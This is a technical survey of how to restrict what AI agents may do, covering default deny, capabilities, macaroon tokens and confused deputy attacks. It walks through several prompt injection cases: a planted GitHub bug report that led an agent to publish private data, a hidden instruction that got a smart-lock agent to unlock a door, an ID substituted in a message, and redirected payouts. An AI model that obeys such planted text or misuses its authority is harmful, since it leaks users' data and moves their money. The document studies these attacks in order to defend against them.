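Zhang's seven boundary tests used an agent with the same single entry as the research agent above. They covered forbidden targets, the reserved areas, the wrong action type, the exemption for reading and root's power to override. The tests passed, which shows that the code works in ordinary cases, but they omit its weakest cases, such as an agent with `**` or a creator who grants a wider pattern than their own.

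Zhang also argues for five invariants, properties that should hold whatever the agents do. The boundary invariant is that the kernel never commits or logs an action outside W(p). Zhang argues that this holds because the check comes first, nothing reaches the log without passing it, and a rejection ends the process. This reasoning is sound for the model, but the program differs from it. The test agent had no entry for observing anything, yet the kernel let it observe and logs such actions, so one of the seven successful scenarios is a counterexample to the invariant as written.

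These arguments are proof sketches, which a person has to read and judge. In a machine-checked proof, software verifies each step and often the link to the code. Zhang lists machine-checked proof as future work and, for now, assumes that the kernel's code is correct. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang calls PunkGo a "verified kernel", a stronger claim than the sketches support.

The timings come from 200 runs of each action type on a fast desktop computer.

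| Action type | Median | 95th percentile | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| observe | 0.67 ms | 0.88 ms | 1.8 ms |
| create | 1.27 ms | 1.67 ms | 3.3 ms |
| mutate | 1.27 ms | 1.68 ms | 15.5 ms |
| execute | 1.26 ms | 1.81 ms | 2.7 ms |

Median latencies of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds are negligible next to the seconds a language model takes to respond. They cover the whole process, and Zhang attributes most of the time to storing the event and updating the structure that makes the log tamper-evident, so they reveal little about how much delay default deny itself adds. The kernel handled about 400 actions a second, far fewer than the 77,000 operations that Agent OS Kernel's developers report for their policy check. The two figures come from different machines and workloads, but a gap that large fits Zhang's explanation that storage is the bottleneck.

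### Is the table fair to AIOS?

The table that contrasts "Permission hashmap" with "Capability, default deny" has eight other rows, and some of them are unfair to AIOS. Zhang enters "None" for human approval under AIOS, which overlooks the confirmation prompt that Mei and colleagues describe. "Unfinished" would have been fairer. PunkGo's entry in that row, a hold with a 20 percent charge, doesn't show that the agent may already have acted.

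In the first row, Zhang lists the trusted computing base as the language model for AIOS and the kernel for PunkGo. Zhang later explains that the AIOS entry means its security boundary does not extend below the layer that schedules language models, not that its designers chose to trust a model. The entry is still misleading, because AIOS's access check is a few lines of ordinary Python that look up a number, with no model involved. The code is faulty but deterministic. "Unverified Python program" would describe AIOS's base more accurately, and "unverified Rust program" would describe PunkGo's.

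Zhang's comparison of PunkGo with AIOS is better supported on the audit log. Mei and colleagues promised logs of access requests and permission changes in an early version of the AIOS paper, but the access manager they later printed keeps none. PunkGo does keep a log, and Zhang tested it by altering a stored event without going through the kernel. The altered event no longer matched its fingerprint, so verification failed, as it should. The comparison is most useful on record-keeping, which is the subject of Zhang's paper.

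### Rivet's permission tree

PunkGo's refusals apply to records, while those in agentOS, a product from the software company Rivet, apply to the actions themselves. Each agent runs in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files, processes and network connections. Rivet's *Security Model* describes a kernel outside the agent's code that handles every system call the code makes, checks it against a permission policy, and blocks any connection the policy forbids. Rivet warns that the product is in beta and still under security review, and its documentation reports no tests of the boundary.

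The policy is a tree with one branch, or "scope", for each kind of resource: files, network, child processes, process control, environment variables and functions that the host program offers to the agent. A scope can be "allow" or "deny", or it can hold detailed rules and a default for requests that no rule matches. Unlike PunkGo's entries, the file rules can restrict reading, so the firm could let the research agent read one folder and refuse it everything else.

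Rivet merges the developer's policy over a built-in one, so any scope the developer leaves out keeps its built-in setting. The company describes the system as "deny by default", but that is true only of access to the outside world. In the version of Rivet's *Permissions* that was online in August 2026, the built-in policy denied the network and allowed files, child processes, process control and environment variables. Rivet reasons that programs need these resources to run, and that the resources exist only inside the virtual machine. This is sensible, but it can surprise a developer who writes a one-line policy and assumes that it refuses everything else. The default for host functions was riskier. Rivet denied them at first, but if a developer registered some and wrote no rule for them, the system allowed them all. A firm that registered a payment function could therefore give an agent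 access to it without writing a grant.

Rules in that version could deny as well as allow, and the last matching rule won. A developer could therefore write "everything except this folder" in two lines, which PunkGo's format cannot express. But a broad "allow" at the end of the list cancelled every "deny" above it, so a reviewer had to read the whole list.

The network default had changed by 11 November 2026, when the company last updated Rivet's *Permissions*. An agent with no network policy can now reach a built-in list of language model providers' addresses. Most agents need that access, but it means that an update can change what "default deny" refuses. A firm that relies on a default should write it out in its own policy, or at least test it after each new release.

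### What allow rules cost

Saltzer and Schroeder argued for default deny on the grounds that people notice a missing permission quickly, because something stops working. But work is lost each time this happens. If the research agent starts a folder for December's notes, its entry for `workspace/docs/*` doesn't cover the files inside, and an overnight job may fail at the first one. The firm cannot easily foresee this, because it writes the entry when it creates the agent, and the agent only later decides how to organise its notes.

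In Rivet, even a narrow network grant can need detailed rules. To let an agent contact a single outside service, the developer writes one pattern that permits looking up the service's address and another that permits connecting to it. A detailed rule set also replaces the built-in network settings, so the agent can no longer connect to servers inside its own virtual machine unless the developer adds rules for that too. For example, an agent that starts a small web server to test its code might be unable to reach it because the developer granted access to an unrelated service. The rule set also drops the built-in list of model providers, so an agent that calls its model from inside the virtual machine needs an entry for that address.

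After a few failures like these, the firm may be tempted to write `workspace/docs/**` once instead of adding an entry for every new folder of notes. This wildcard also covers folders that don't exist yet, such as one a colleague later creates for salary letters. A bare `**` ends the refusals altogether, and in PunkGo it also opens the kernel's reserved areas.

Clear error messages reduce the pressure to grant broad permissions, because they make the narrow fix almost as quick as the broad one. PunkGo's error includes the actor, the action and the target, which are all that a new entry needs. Rivet's includes the blocked address and the part of the policy that blocked it. A developer can run an agent on typical tasks in a test environment, collect the refusals and write entries for them. With PunkGo, the developer has to collect the messages on the agent's side, since the kernel's log omits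 them. Somebody also has to review the list before approving it. If the agent read a malicious web page during the test, some of the refused requests came from the attacker, and approving the whole list would grant those too.

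## Giving agents capabilities they cannot forge

PunkGo's developers call its permissions capabilities, but its agents don't hold them and only name a target. If holding a capability lets an agent act, something must stop the agent from forging one. An operating-system kernel can keep capabilities in memory that agents cannot access. A language runtime or compiler can control what an agent's code can refer to. A service can also sign each capability it issues and reject any that lack a valid signature.

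### Capabilities in kernel memory

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel stripped down to a few basic jobs, with about 10,000 lines of code. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Maysara Alhindi runs teams of AI agents on it and puts each agent and each tool in its own protection domain. A protection domain is one program with its own memory and its own set of capabilities. The kernel stores that set in memory that no program can access, and the program refers to a capability by its position, or slot, in the set. An agent can ask for any slot number it likes, but the kernel refuses if the slot is empty.

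Alhindi's example is the accounts office of a small firm, where five agents process invoices with five tools. Each tool is a small C program that controls access to one resource, such as the mailbox or the bank. An agent calls a tool through a channel, which is a capability for sending a request to one other protection domain and waiting for the reply. When access to a whole tool would give an agent too much power, Alhindi splits the tool into functions with a channel each. The bank tool has separate functions for approving a payment, making a payment, reading the account's status and adding a payee. The approval agent approves payments and the payment agent makes them. Neither can do the other's job, so a payment needs both agents.

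A permitted call goes through these steps (the numbers are invented):

1. The payment agent's model asks to pay an invoice that the approval agent has approved.
2. The agent's program puts the details in a short message and calls slot 5, which contains its channel to the pay function.
3. The kernel finds the channel, adds the number that belongs to it, 12, and switches to the bank tool.
4. The bank tool looks up 12 in a table and finds "payment agent, pay". It makes the payment, records which agent asked and replies.

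The number 12 is a badge that the kernel delivers with every call. The caller cannot change it, so the bank tool does not have to rely on a name in the message to identify the caller.

Suppose an email contains an instruction to pay an invoice, and the email agent's model follows it. This agent's only tool channel leads to the mailbox. Its program calls slot 5, which is empty, so the kernel rejects the call and the bank tool never runs. Learning that the payment agent uses slot 5 and badge 12 wouldn't help an attacker, because the kernel looks up slot numbers in the caller's own set of capabilities, and callers do not send badges.

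The bank tool's list of badges is a small permission table, so this system mixes the two designs. The kernel blocks any call for which the agent lacks a capability, whatever the table contains. The tool uses the table to look up which operation a delivered call is requesting, so a wrong entry could turn a request for the account's status into a payment. Software generates the table when it builds the system, which makes such a mistake less likely than if a person typed it in.

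An attacker who takes over the payment agent can use its channels for as long as the takeover lasts, but can't use them from another program, because the slot numbers are useless there. No agent can gain a channel after the system starts. The attacker can still misuse the agent's existing channels, since a channel to the pay function doesn't restrict who receives the money. For this reason, the limits sharply reduced successful prompt injections in Alhindi's tests but did not eliminate them.

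The kernel also rations processor time through capabilities. Each agent has a budget of 20 milliseconds per scheduling period, and a tool runs on the budget of the agent that called it, so a hijacked agent that floods the bank tool with calls uses up only its own time. A supervisor program can stop that agent while the others keep working.

### How far seL4's proofs reach

The main reason to trust seL4 is a set of mathematical proofs checked by the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL. One shows that the kernel's C code follows its specification. Others show that a program can change only what its capabilities let it change, and learn only what they let it read. The proofs apply to particular configurations and hardware platforms. They assume that the hardware works and the system starts correctly, and they don't cover timing channels, through which one program learns something from how long another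 takes.

Alhindi's prototype is not a verified configuration because it is a debug build and uses a scheduler and a 64-bit Arm platform that the proofs do not cover. It runs on QEMU, a program that imitates the hardware. Researchers are still verifying the setup code of Microkit, the toolkit that creates the protection domains and channels.

Even in a verified configuration, the proofs would cover only the kernel. The firm would also have to trust the C code of the bank tool, the supervisor, the device drivers, the generator that turns a policy file into a system, and the policy itself. Eleven of the prototype's 22 protection domains contain drivers and network software. The agents reach their language model through a relay on the host computer, outside seL4. QEMU, not the kernel, restricts what they can reach on the network. The firm does not have to trust the model or any code in an agent's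 protection domain.

### Capabilities as records in a runtime

*Agent libOS* (Yingqi Zhang, 2026; not the Zhang who wrote PunkGo) keeps capabilities in ordinary software instead. It is a Python runtime that runs agents and carries out their requests. Each capability is a record that names a resource, the permitted operations, the issuer and the agent that holds it. The record can also include an expiry time, a limit on the number of uses or a requirement to ask a human. Knowing the name of a file or service doesn't give an agent access to it, because the runtime checks for a record that names that agent as the holder.

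The record is much like an entry in a permission table, since the check begins with which agent is asking. The runtime identifies the agent process that made the request, so the agent does not have to identify itself. Unlike a plain table entry, each record also includes the chain of grants it came from, and an agent that passes on a grant can narrow it but not widen it.

A matching record is only one of six conditions for a request r from an agent process p:

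admit(p, r) = live(p) ∧ capability(p, r) ∧ task(p, r) ∧ approval(p, r) ∧ budget(p, r) ∧ operation(r)

A request is allowed only if the process making it is running and holds a suitable capability. The request must fall within any limits on the current task, and either a fixed rule or a human must approve it, though human approval cannot make up for a missing capability. The agent must also have enough budget left, and the request must go through the runtime's own operation for that kind of resource. If a request would send data out, a separate check compares the data's sensitivity with what the recipient may receive.

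Zhang designed the system for agents that write their own tools while they work. Suppose the research agent writes a tool called `pay_invoice`. The tool appears in the model's tool list, but the agent's capabilities stay the same. When the tool runs, it can reach the runtime only through a single request function, and its request to pay fails there like any other request the agent lacks the capability to make.

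To test the boundary, Yingqi Zhang ran 33 scripted tasks on the full system, on three simpler designs and on versions with one part removed.

| Set-up | Safe tasks | Unauthorised effects |
|---|---|---|
| Full Agent libOS | 33 of 33 | 0 of 119 |
| Plain wrapper around tools | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 |
| Wrapper that asks for confirmation | 13 of 33 | 20 of 64 |
| Filter by category of tool | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 |
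| Without separate memory areas for agents | 31 of 33 | 2 of 121 |
| Without narrowing for child agents | 32 of 33 | 1 of 120 |
| Without approval at the point of action | 33 of 33 | 0 of 118 |

The full system also refused none of the 119 actions it should have allowed. These results show that the checks work in the cases Zhang wrote for them, but not how Agent libOS compares with competing products, because the three simpler designs leave out protections on purpose. Removing approval at the point of action made no task unsafe, so the suite provides no evidence that this approval step improves safety. In a separate test with a real language model, all 12 runs of four workflows, such as issuing a customer's refund, were safe and successful.

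The trusted computing base is much larger than seL4's. It includes the runtime, the Python interpreter, the database, the host operating system and the software that connects to outside services. Anyone who can write directly to the database can alter the records. Tools written by agents run in Deno, a separate runtime for JavaScript and TypeScript, but Zhang doesn't claim that this confines arbitrary code. If the firm gives an agent a shell, the programs it starts can use the host account's powers without going through the runtime's checks.

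### Capabilities that a compiler tracks

In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), Odersky, Zhao and colleagues have the agent write a short program instead of calling tools one at a time. Their system, TACIT, compiles each program before running it and rejects any that uses a capability it should not have. The programs are in Scala 3, where a capability can be an ordinary object representing, for example, a folder or a network connection. TACIT forbids the language features, such as unchecked type conversions, that would let code forge such an object or hide its use.

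The compiler records which capabilities each piece of code can reach. For example, a function that takes text and writes it to a file `f` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`. The braces list the capabilities the function can use, and `Unit` means that it returns no useful value. A function of type `String -> Unit` can use no capabilities, so it cannot write to a file or contact the network.

TACIT uses this to protect secrets. It wraps the contents of a confidential file in a container that accepts only functions with no capabilities. If the file is the firm's ledger, the agent can write code that adds up the payments, but the compiler rejects code that emails them. When the code prints the total, the user sees the number and the agent's model sees `Classified(****)`. If the task needs a language model to read the ledger, a separate trusted model reads it, and its answer stays in the container.

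A capability for a folder lasts only for the block of code that requested it, and the compiler rejects code that tries to save it for later. While the program runs, the library still compares each file path with the permitted folder and each network address with a list, so this system contains small permission tables too. An attacker who controls the model can submit any program, but cannot copy a capability out as text.

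Odersky and colleagues tested two models on 120 combinations of an ordinary task and a planted instruction, plus 11 requests to reveal secrets. With the container in place, neither model leaked a secret in any of its 131 trials. One model completed 99.2 percent of the ordinary tasks and the other completed 90.0 percent. On AgentDojo, a standard prompt-injection benchmark, one of 1,926 attacks succeeded, and only because the agent quoted a hotel review that mentioned the attacker's preferred hotel.

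These results depend on the compiler, the Scala runtime, TACIT's library and the trusted model working correctly. Researchers have machine-checked proofs for the basic type system, but not yet a full argument for the restricted language agents write in. TACIT also does not stop an agent from leaking a secret slowly through timing, and the compiler's rules do not apply to any outside program the agent starts.

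### Signing a token

A kernel or runtime can protect capabilities only inside the system it controls. If the payments agent has to use a bank's server on the internet, the capability must be sent as data. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) presents a token designed for this purpose. The token relies on a message authentication code, often computed with HMAC, which is a short value that only someone with the secret key can feasibly compute for a given message.

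The tests in docs.rs' *macaroon 0.3.0*, a library for the Rust language, contain a worked example that happens to involve a bank. The bank starts with a root key K, which it never reveals, and a public label that tells it which key it used. The signatures are:

s₀ = HMAC(K, label)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, first restriction)

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, second restriction)

Each signature is the key for the next one. With the library's values, shortened here, the chain is:

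| Signature | Message | Value |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | `we used our secret key` | `e3d9e029…17d0552f` |
| s₁ | `account = 3735928559` | `1efe4763…dbb82128` |
| s₂ | `time < 2020-01-01T00:00` | `b5f06c8c…6a611c49` |

The finished token contains the label, both restrictions in plain text and only the last signature, s₂. To check a request, the bank uses the label to find K, repeats the three calculations and compares its result with the token's signature. It also checks that the request concerns the right account and arrives before the deadline.

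The payments agent can add a third restriction without contacting the bank, because it has s₂, the key for the next step. It cannot remove the time limit, because the bank would then expect s₁ as the signature. To get s₁, the agent would have to recover an HMAC key from its output, s₂, or compute s₁ using s₀ or K, which it doesn't have. Changing the date or deleting the account restriction fails for the same reason. This protection applies only if the agent never had the wider token, since an agent that kept a copy ending in s₁ can use that instead.

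The library rejects any token with a restriction that the checking service doesn't recognise. In one test, adding `OS = Windows XP` to a token makes the check fail because the service has no rule for it. That default is safe, but a token that doesn't mention operations allows all of them, including any that the service introduces later. Birgisson and colleagues describe a storage service that adds a delete operation, which older tokens may not rule out. They suggest that the service refuse deletion by default and allow it only with newly issued tokens.

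A restriction can also require a third party's agreement. Suppose the firm's bookkeeper must approve payments through a separate service. Whoever adds the restriction creates a fresh key and encrypts one copy for the bank and another, with the condition to check, for the approval service. If the bookkeeper agrees, the approval service uses the key to issue a second macaroon, which may last only seconds. The agent binds the two macaroons together and sends both to the bank. The bank recovers the key from the first macaroon and uses it to check the second, so it needs no direct relationship with the approval service.

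On the server that Birgisson and colleagues used, one HMAC calculation took 2.8 microseconds, while one signature with RSA, a widely used public-key method, took 458. A Python prototype checked a macaroon in about 96 microseconds. But checking a macaroon requires the root key, which can also be used to issue new ones, so the bank cannot let other companies check its tokens without also letting them create tokens. Public-key signatures avoid this problem but take longer.

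### What a thief gets from a token

A macaroon works for anyone who presents it. Someone who copies the payments agent's token can do everything it permits until it expires or the bank revokes it. Restrictions make a stolen token less useful, for example by limiting it to a few seconds or to one network address. An address restriction does not help if the attacker is steering the agent that runs at that address. Anyone who steals the bank's root key can issue tokens with no restrictions.

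Putting a token in a language model's context, the text that the model receives, is especially risky. An agent usually sends its model the conversation so far at each step, so the token goes to the model's provider repeatedly and may end up in logs. The model can also copy the token into an email, a web search or a note that another agent reads, and an attacker could plant an instruction to do this in a web page.

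Odersky and colleagues measured a similar risk when they ran their tests without the protective container. The agents could then read files of API keys, the tokens that give a program access to an online service, and other confidential documents. When a user asked for the secrets, sometimes while posing as an administrator, MiniMax M2.5 revealed them in 8 of 11 trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2 of 11. Instructions planted in the project's files succeeded in 3 of 120 trials with MiniMax and none with Claude. The sample of direct requests is small, and the agents had to open a file to find the secrets, which they would not need to do if a token were already in the context.

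Developers therefore keep tokens outside the model and give agents references to them. In Alhindi's system, agents never receive the API key for their language model, because the relay adds it to each request. A tool can likewise keep its token in its own protection domain. In Agent libOS, the operator sets the addresses and credentials of outside services in advance, and the model can only choose a service by name, so a leaked name such as "bank" is useless outside the system.

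The component that holds the token must still check which agent sent each request. If it added the bank's token to any request that contained the word "bank", every agent that could contact it would have access to the money. In seL4, the agent needs a channel to the component, and in Agent libOS, it needs a capability record for the service.

Hiding a token doesn't narrow what it permits. Alhindi describes an attack on an agent that read bug reports in a public GitHub repository, a shared store of code. One report told the agent to copy data from private repositories into a public one. The agent's token covered them all, so it could do this without anyone stealing the token. The firm could guard against both problems by giving its bank tool a macaroon for a single account, which the bank would enforce, and having the kernel let only the payments agent call the tool.

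### What it costs to adopt capabilities

Most existing agent software cannot run directly in an seL4 protection domain because seL4 has no POSIX environment, the standard set of Unix functions that most programs expect. Alhindi had to write the agents' main loop in MicroPython, a small version of Python, and the tools as small C programs. The firm could run its existing agent framework in a Linux virtual machine on seL4 and keep only the tools in separate protection domains, but it would lose some of the isolation between agents.

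The layout of Alhindi's system cannot change after it starts, so it suits an accounts office better than a team whose agents create helpers mid-task. The fixed layout lets the firm examine everything the team may reach before it runs. seL4 itself lets programs create and revoke capabilities while running, but the firm would then have to keep its analysis up to date. Alhindi did not measure speed because timings on emulated hardware would mean little.

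Capabilities are also unfamiliar to most developers. Alhindi cites studies of CHERI, a processor design with built-in capabilities, in which developers understood the idea but struggled to apply it in code. A generator that turns a short policy file into a complete seL4 system hides much of this difficulty. Someone still has to decide how to divide the tools into functions, and a firm that gives every agent the whole bank tool gets little benefit from the kernel.

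Scala requires less change, because TACIT runs on an ordinary computer and existing agents can connect to it unchanged. TACIT's reusable code is about 1,000 lines, and each new area of work needs a few hundred more to describe its tools. Writing Scala did not make the agents noticeably worse. In simulated customer service, three models did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better than with ordinary tool calls, while one model's success rate at fixing software faults fell from 43.3 to 41.7 percent. At most 8 percent of the programs in the customer-service tests needed a second attempt.

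The compiler feature behind TACIT is still experimental. It adds little delay, taking less than 15 percent of the time needed to compile Scala's standard library, according to *What's in the Box* (2025). But *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) reports difficulties with two common parts of that library, error handling and background tasks. The compiler could list the individual capabilities a piece of code may use, but it could not exclude a whole kind of capability. The paper proposes an extension that would let it do so.

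Agent libOS and macaroons fit most easily into existing systems, since Agent libOS runs on ordinary Python and macaroons need only a common cryptographic function. However, macaroons have no formal standard. In slides from a talk, Madden (2024) lists this among the reasons not to use them and describes the de facto standard library as quirky and not widely liked. A firm can issue macaroons for its own tools, but the payments agent could use one at the firm's bank only if the bank supported them too.

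## Stopping an agent from using its authority for someone else

An agent without access to a resource can sometimes reach it by asking a more powerful agent for help. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes this problem using a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare's customers shared a compiler, and each customer could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file called STAT in the SYSX directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files in that directory. The billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. One customer learned that name and gave it as the file for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write there,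 and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy found no obvious line of code to blame. The compiler could not refuse every file in SYSX, because some customers might have a legitimate reason to write there. The code for debugging output was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission.

The customer gave the compiler the right to write to the customer's files, and Tymshare gave it the right to write in SYSX. When the compiler opened a file, it had no way to specify which right to use. In a confused deputy attack, one party names a resource and the program opens it using another party's authority in a way that party did not intend. The compiler stayed within its permissions, so checking them reveals nothing wrong.

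### The same attack on the mail agent

Suppose the firm lets the mail agent read a payments file so that the agent can send the bookkeeper a copy each month. The firm also lets the research agent ask the mail agent to send reports. The research agent then reads a malicious web page with instructions to have the mail agent send a report to an outside address, with the payments file attached.

A file can leak under a permission table even when the table refuses by default and every entry is what the firm intended. Suppose a mail agent's entry for the payments file is "read" and a research agent has no entry for it. If the research agent chooses that file for the mail agent to read, the system checks only the mail agent's rights and allows the request.

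In a capability system, a request to attach a file must include a capability for that file. The research agent can pass on a capability for its notes, but it has none for the payments file. Typing that file's name into the message does not supply one, so the mail agent has nothing to attach. The mail agent keeps its own capability for the monthly copy.

This works only if the mail agent attaches nothing except what came with the request. If it takes a file name from the message and searches its own capabilities for a match, the attack succeeds again.

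| Request | Permission table | Capability comes with the request | Mail agent searches its own capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent: attach the research notes | sent | sent | sent |
| Research agent: attach the payments file | leaked | nothing to attach | leaked |
| Monthly copy to the bookkeeper | sent | sent | sent |

### Checking everyone in the chain

A firm that uses a table can have the system check more than the last agent. Suppose a request passes through agents p₁ to pₙ before it reaches an object o. With A as the access matrix, the system allows an operation x only if

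x ∈ A[pᵢ, o] for every i from 1 to n

The research agent has no "read" for the payments file, so the system refuses the request.

However, this rule also blocks work that deputies are meant to do. The mail agent may ask the payments agent to pay an invoice but may not pay anything itself, so the rule would block every payment it requests. Tymshare's compiler could not have updated STAT while working for a customer who had no right to write there. The system has to distinguish the actions a deputy takes for the requester from those it takes for itself. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities before opening a file. According to Hardy, some programs soon needed more than two, and the change covered only files.

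The system also needs a reliable record of who made the original request, since the operating system sees only the mail agent asking for a file. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), which sets out security requirements for teams of agents, would require each agent's authority to carry cryptographic proof that it comes from a person's grant. But even a perfect record of requests can miss the source of an attack. If the research agent copies a planted instruction into its notes and the mail agent reads it the next day, the research agent has made no request for the system to check. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes keeping two records, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where information came from, and consulting both whenever an agent calls a tool.

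*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a defence of this kind. The paper first demonstrates the attack on a version of AIOS in which agents broadcast messages to one another. A user installs a search agent whose developer has hidden an instruction in its prompt. When the user searches for something, the agent asks the others to unlock the front door, and the smart-lock agent does so. An instruction planted in retrieved content can make an honest search agent make the same request.

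SEAgent keeps a graph with an arrow for each message, tool call and result. Before a tool runs, it checks the path leading to that tool against a list of policies. One policy blocks every tool above the lowest sensitivity level if an unverified agent appears earlier in the path, so the search agent can no longer open the door through the smart-lock agent. These checks took three to six milliseconds on average.

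SEAgent allows any action that no policy matches, so it won't block a harmful action if someone forgot to write a policy for it. It also relies on fixed labels for agents and tools, which can block legitimate tasks. In one benchmark, it refused two such tasks because the agent had consulted Wikipedia before trying to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so this would again allow the attacks that the policy prevents. Their evidence that SEAgent stops confused deputies is also limited, because it comes only from the smart-lock case.

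### The argument over lists and capabilities

Miller and colleagues make the confused deputy central to their case against treating access-control lists and capabilities as equivalent. A deputy with ambient authority cannot reserve a permission for one purpose, because it never chooses which permission it is using. With access-control lists, anyone can pass the deputy the name of a resource, but if naming a resource requires a capability for it, a customer without access to BILL cannot ask the deputy to use it.

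In a 2015 mailing-list discussion of the paper by Miller and colleagues, Jerry Leichter objected that it answers criticisms of capabilities by describing a richer kind of capability but never considers richer permission lists. He recalled that VMS, an older operating system, combined a file's own list with lists for the process, the group and the whole system, so access could depend on which program was running. Bill Frantz replied that the paper adds nothing to the capability model, since researchers had built systems of that kind in the 1970s.

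Frantz's reply answers the charge of changing the criteria, but Leichter is right that lists can be more expressive than the plain ones in the paper. Even these lists leave part of Hardy's problem unsolved. A list specific to the compiler could let it write to STAT and nothing else in SYSX, which would protect BILL, but a customer could still name STAT as the debugging file and destroy the statistics. The firm has the same problem with its payments file. The mail agent needs that file every month, so the firm cannot remove the entry.

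Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, settled part of the argument with proofs about a small programming language. They compared two sets of rules for running the same programs. Under access control, the system checks each attempt to write to a location. Under the capability rules, a program cannot obtain a reference unless it has the right to write through it. Access control is strictly more permissive, since it runs every program that the capability rules run and also some that they stop, such as a program that copies a forbidden reference without using it. The capability rules prevent the attack on the compiler because the customer cannot obtain a reference to BILL to pass on.

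They don't prevent every confused deputy, though. Rajani and colleagues count a program as safe if, for each location the attacker wants to change, at least one of these conditions holds:

- The final value is the same whatever the attacker does.
- The attacker could have written that value there directly.

Suppose a web server copies text from a public form into a database that only the server can change. Both conditions fail, even under the capability rules. The server uses its own capability on the intended location, and the attacker supplies only the value. Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities stop all such attacks if trusted code never holds a reference to anything the attacker wants to change, but they concede that this restriction makes the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

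Miller and colleagues had already accepted that capabilities do not protect a careless program. A deputy has to keep track of what each capability is for, and one that tries every capability it holds until one works can still be confused. Unlike ambient authority, capabilities let a program keep its authorities separate, but the program still has to do this itself.

### When the model is the deputy

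An ordinary compiler can keep two authorities apart by storing the capability for STAT in one variable and the customer's capability in another. In an agent, a language model chooses the tool and the details of each call, and it cannot reliably tell which authority should go with each instruction in its input. An agent that holds several capabilities can therefore be a confused deputy even when no other agent is involved.

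*GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 2025) describes the GitHub attack mentioned earlier. Invariant Labs connected an agent running Claude 4 Opus to a test GitHub account through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools. The account had a public repository and several private ones. After Invariant Labs planted the bug report and asked the agent to look at the open reports, the agent published private details, including the user's salary and plans to move to South America, in a proposed change that anyone could read.

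The application asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Its researchers found no fault in the server's code. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could read the private data because the server operated through the user's account.

Checking the original requester's rights would not have stopped this leak. The user had asked for the bug reports and had every right to read the private repositories. Some definitions of a confused deputy would even exclude the case. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), the term applies when the agent may access a resource but the user may not:

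(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R

Here R is the set of permitted pairs. The paper's example is an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. A check on the user's rights would catch this request. *Delegation Without Trust* defines the term more broadly, as any case where planted text makes an agent use its legitimate authority for an attacker's purpose: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The broader definition suits agents better because the attacker is often the author of a text and never appears as a user.

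Giving the agent a capability for only the public repository would have stopped the GitHub leak, because the agent could not have read the private repositories, whatever instructions the bug report contained. A permission table entry for only that repository would have worked equally well, so this remedy does not favour either design. Invariant Labs suggests limiting an agent to one repository per session, though this would also block a legitimate request to copy a fix from one repository to another.

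If the model chooses the capability for a task after reading the bug report, the attacker can influence the choice. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) gives this job to a trusted program outside the model. The program turns the user's task into a grant that specifies a purpose, the kinds of data involved, and the permitted operations and destinations. For example, an agent that formats a confidential contract may return the result only to the user, so it cannot follow an instruction hidden in the contract to send clauses to an outside address. The program works from templates and does not try to infer what a user wants from free text. If a template includes an unsafe destination, the system will allow data to go there.

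### Permitted actions with the wrong details

Narrow permissions protect less against attacks that need only the functions the task needs, such as changing the recipient of a payment.

Ji and colleagues demonstrated an attack of this kind on CaMeL, a defence that uses two models. One plans the tool calls from the user's request alone, and the other processes untrusted text and cannot change the plan. In their attack, a homeowner asks the agent to give a daughter access to the front door and says that her ID is in a recent message. An attacker adds a line to the message that substitutes a different ID. The agent follows the correct plan and calls the correct function, but gives the attacker access. This is the same problem as the web server's, because the attacker controls only a value, here the ID.

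Agent frameworks often leave such values unchecked. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let the developer decide which tools an agent has, which the paper calls "capability gating", although access to a tool need not depend on an unforgeable capability. None checked by default whether the particular values in a call were authorised.

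In a test on a simulated shop, LangChain carried out a call that redirected the shop's payouts to an attacker's account. ScopeGate, a checker that Mellafe Zuvic wrote, refused the same call because the account was not on the operator's list of verified accounts. ScopeGate also caps the payment amount and refuses a call if the check itself fails. An early version accepted "not a number" as an amount because that value passed a simple comparison with the cap. The operator must keep the list where no model can influence it. Otherwise, the text that changes the recipient could also add the new recipient to the list.

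ScopeGate's list is a small permission table for the details of a call. The firm could get the same effect by replacing the payments agent's general capability to pay with a separate capability for each supplier, tied to that supplier's bank account. An account number in an email would then have no effect. But somebody has to create a new entry or capability when a supplier changes banks, and a fraudster can target that step. Neither method catches a false invoice in a real supplier's name if the payment goes to the account on file. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* acknowledges that an approval agent can approve a false invoice without failing any capability check.

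The system could also track where each value came from. Rajani and colleagues prove that this can stop every attack covered by their definition if the system also tracks indirect influence, such as an attacker's text deciding which of two fixed values a program writes. Their proof covers changes to data but not leaks, and full tracking slows programs down. A strict version would also reject genuine invoices, because their details arrive by email from outside the firm. Rajani and colleagues therefore let a program deliberately accept some outside influence, such as a compiler's bill that depends on the customer's source code. The homeowner made a similar exception by telling the agent to take the ID from a message, and a rule strict enough to block the attacker's ID would also have blocked the daughter's.

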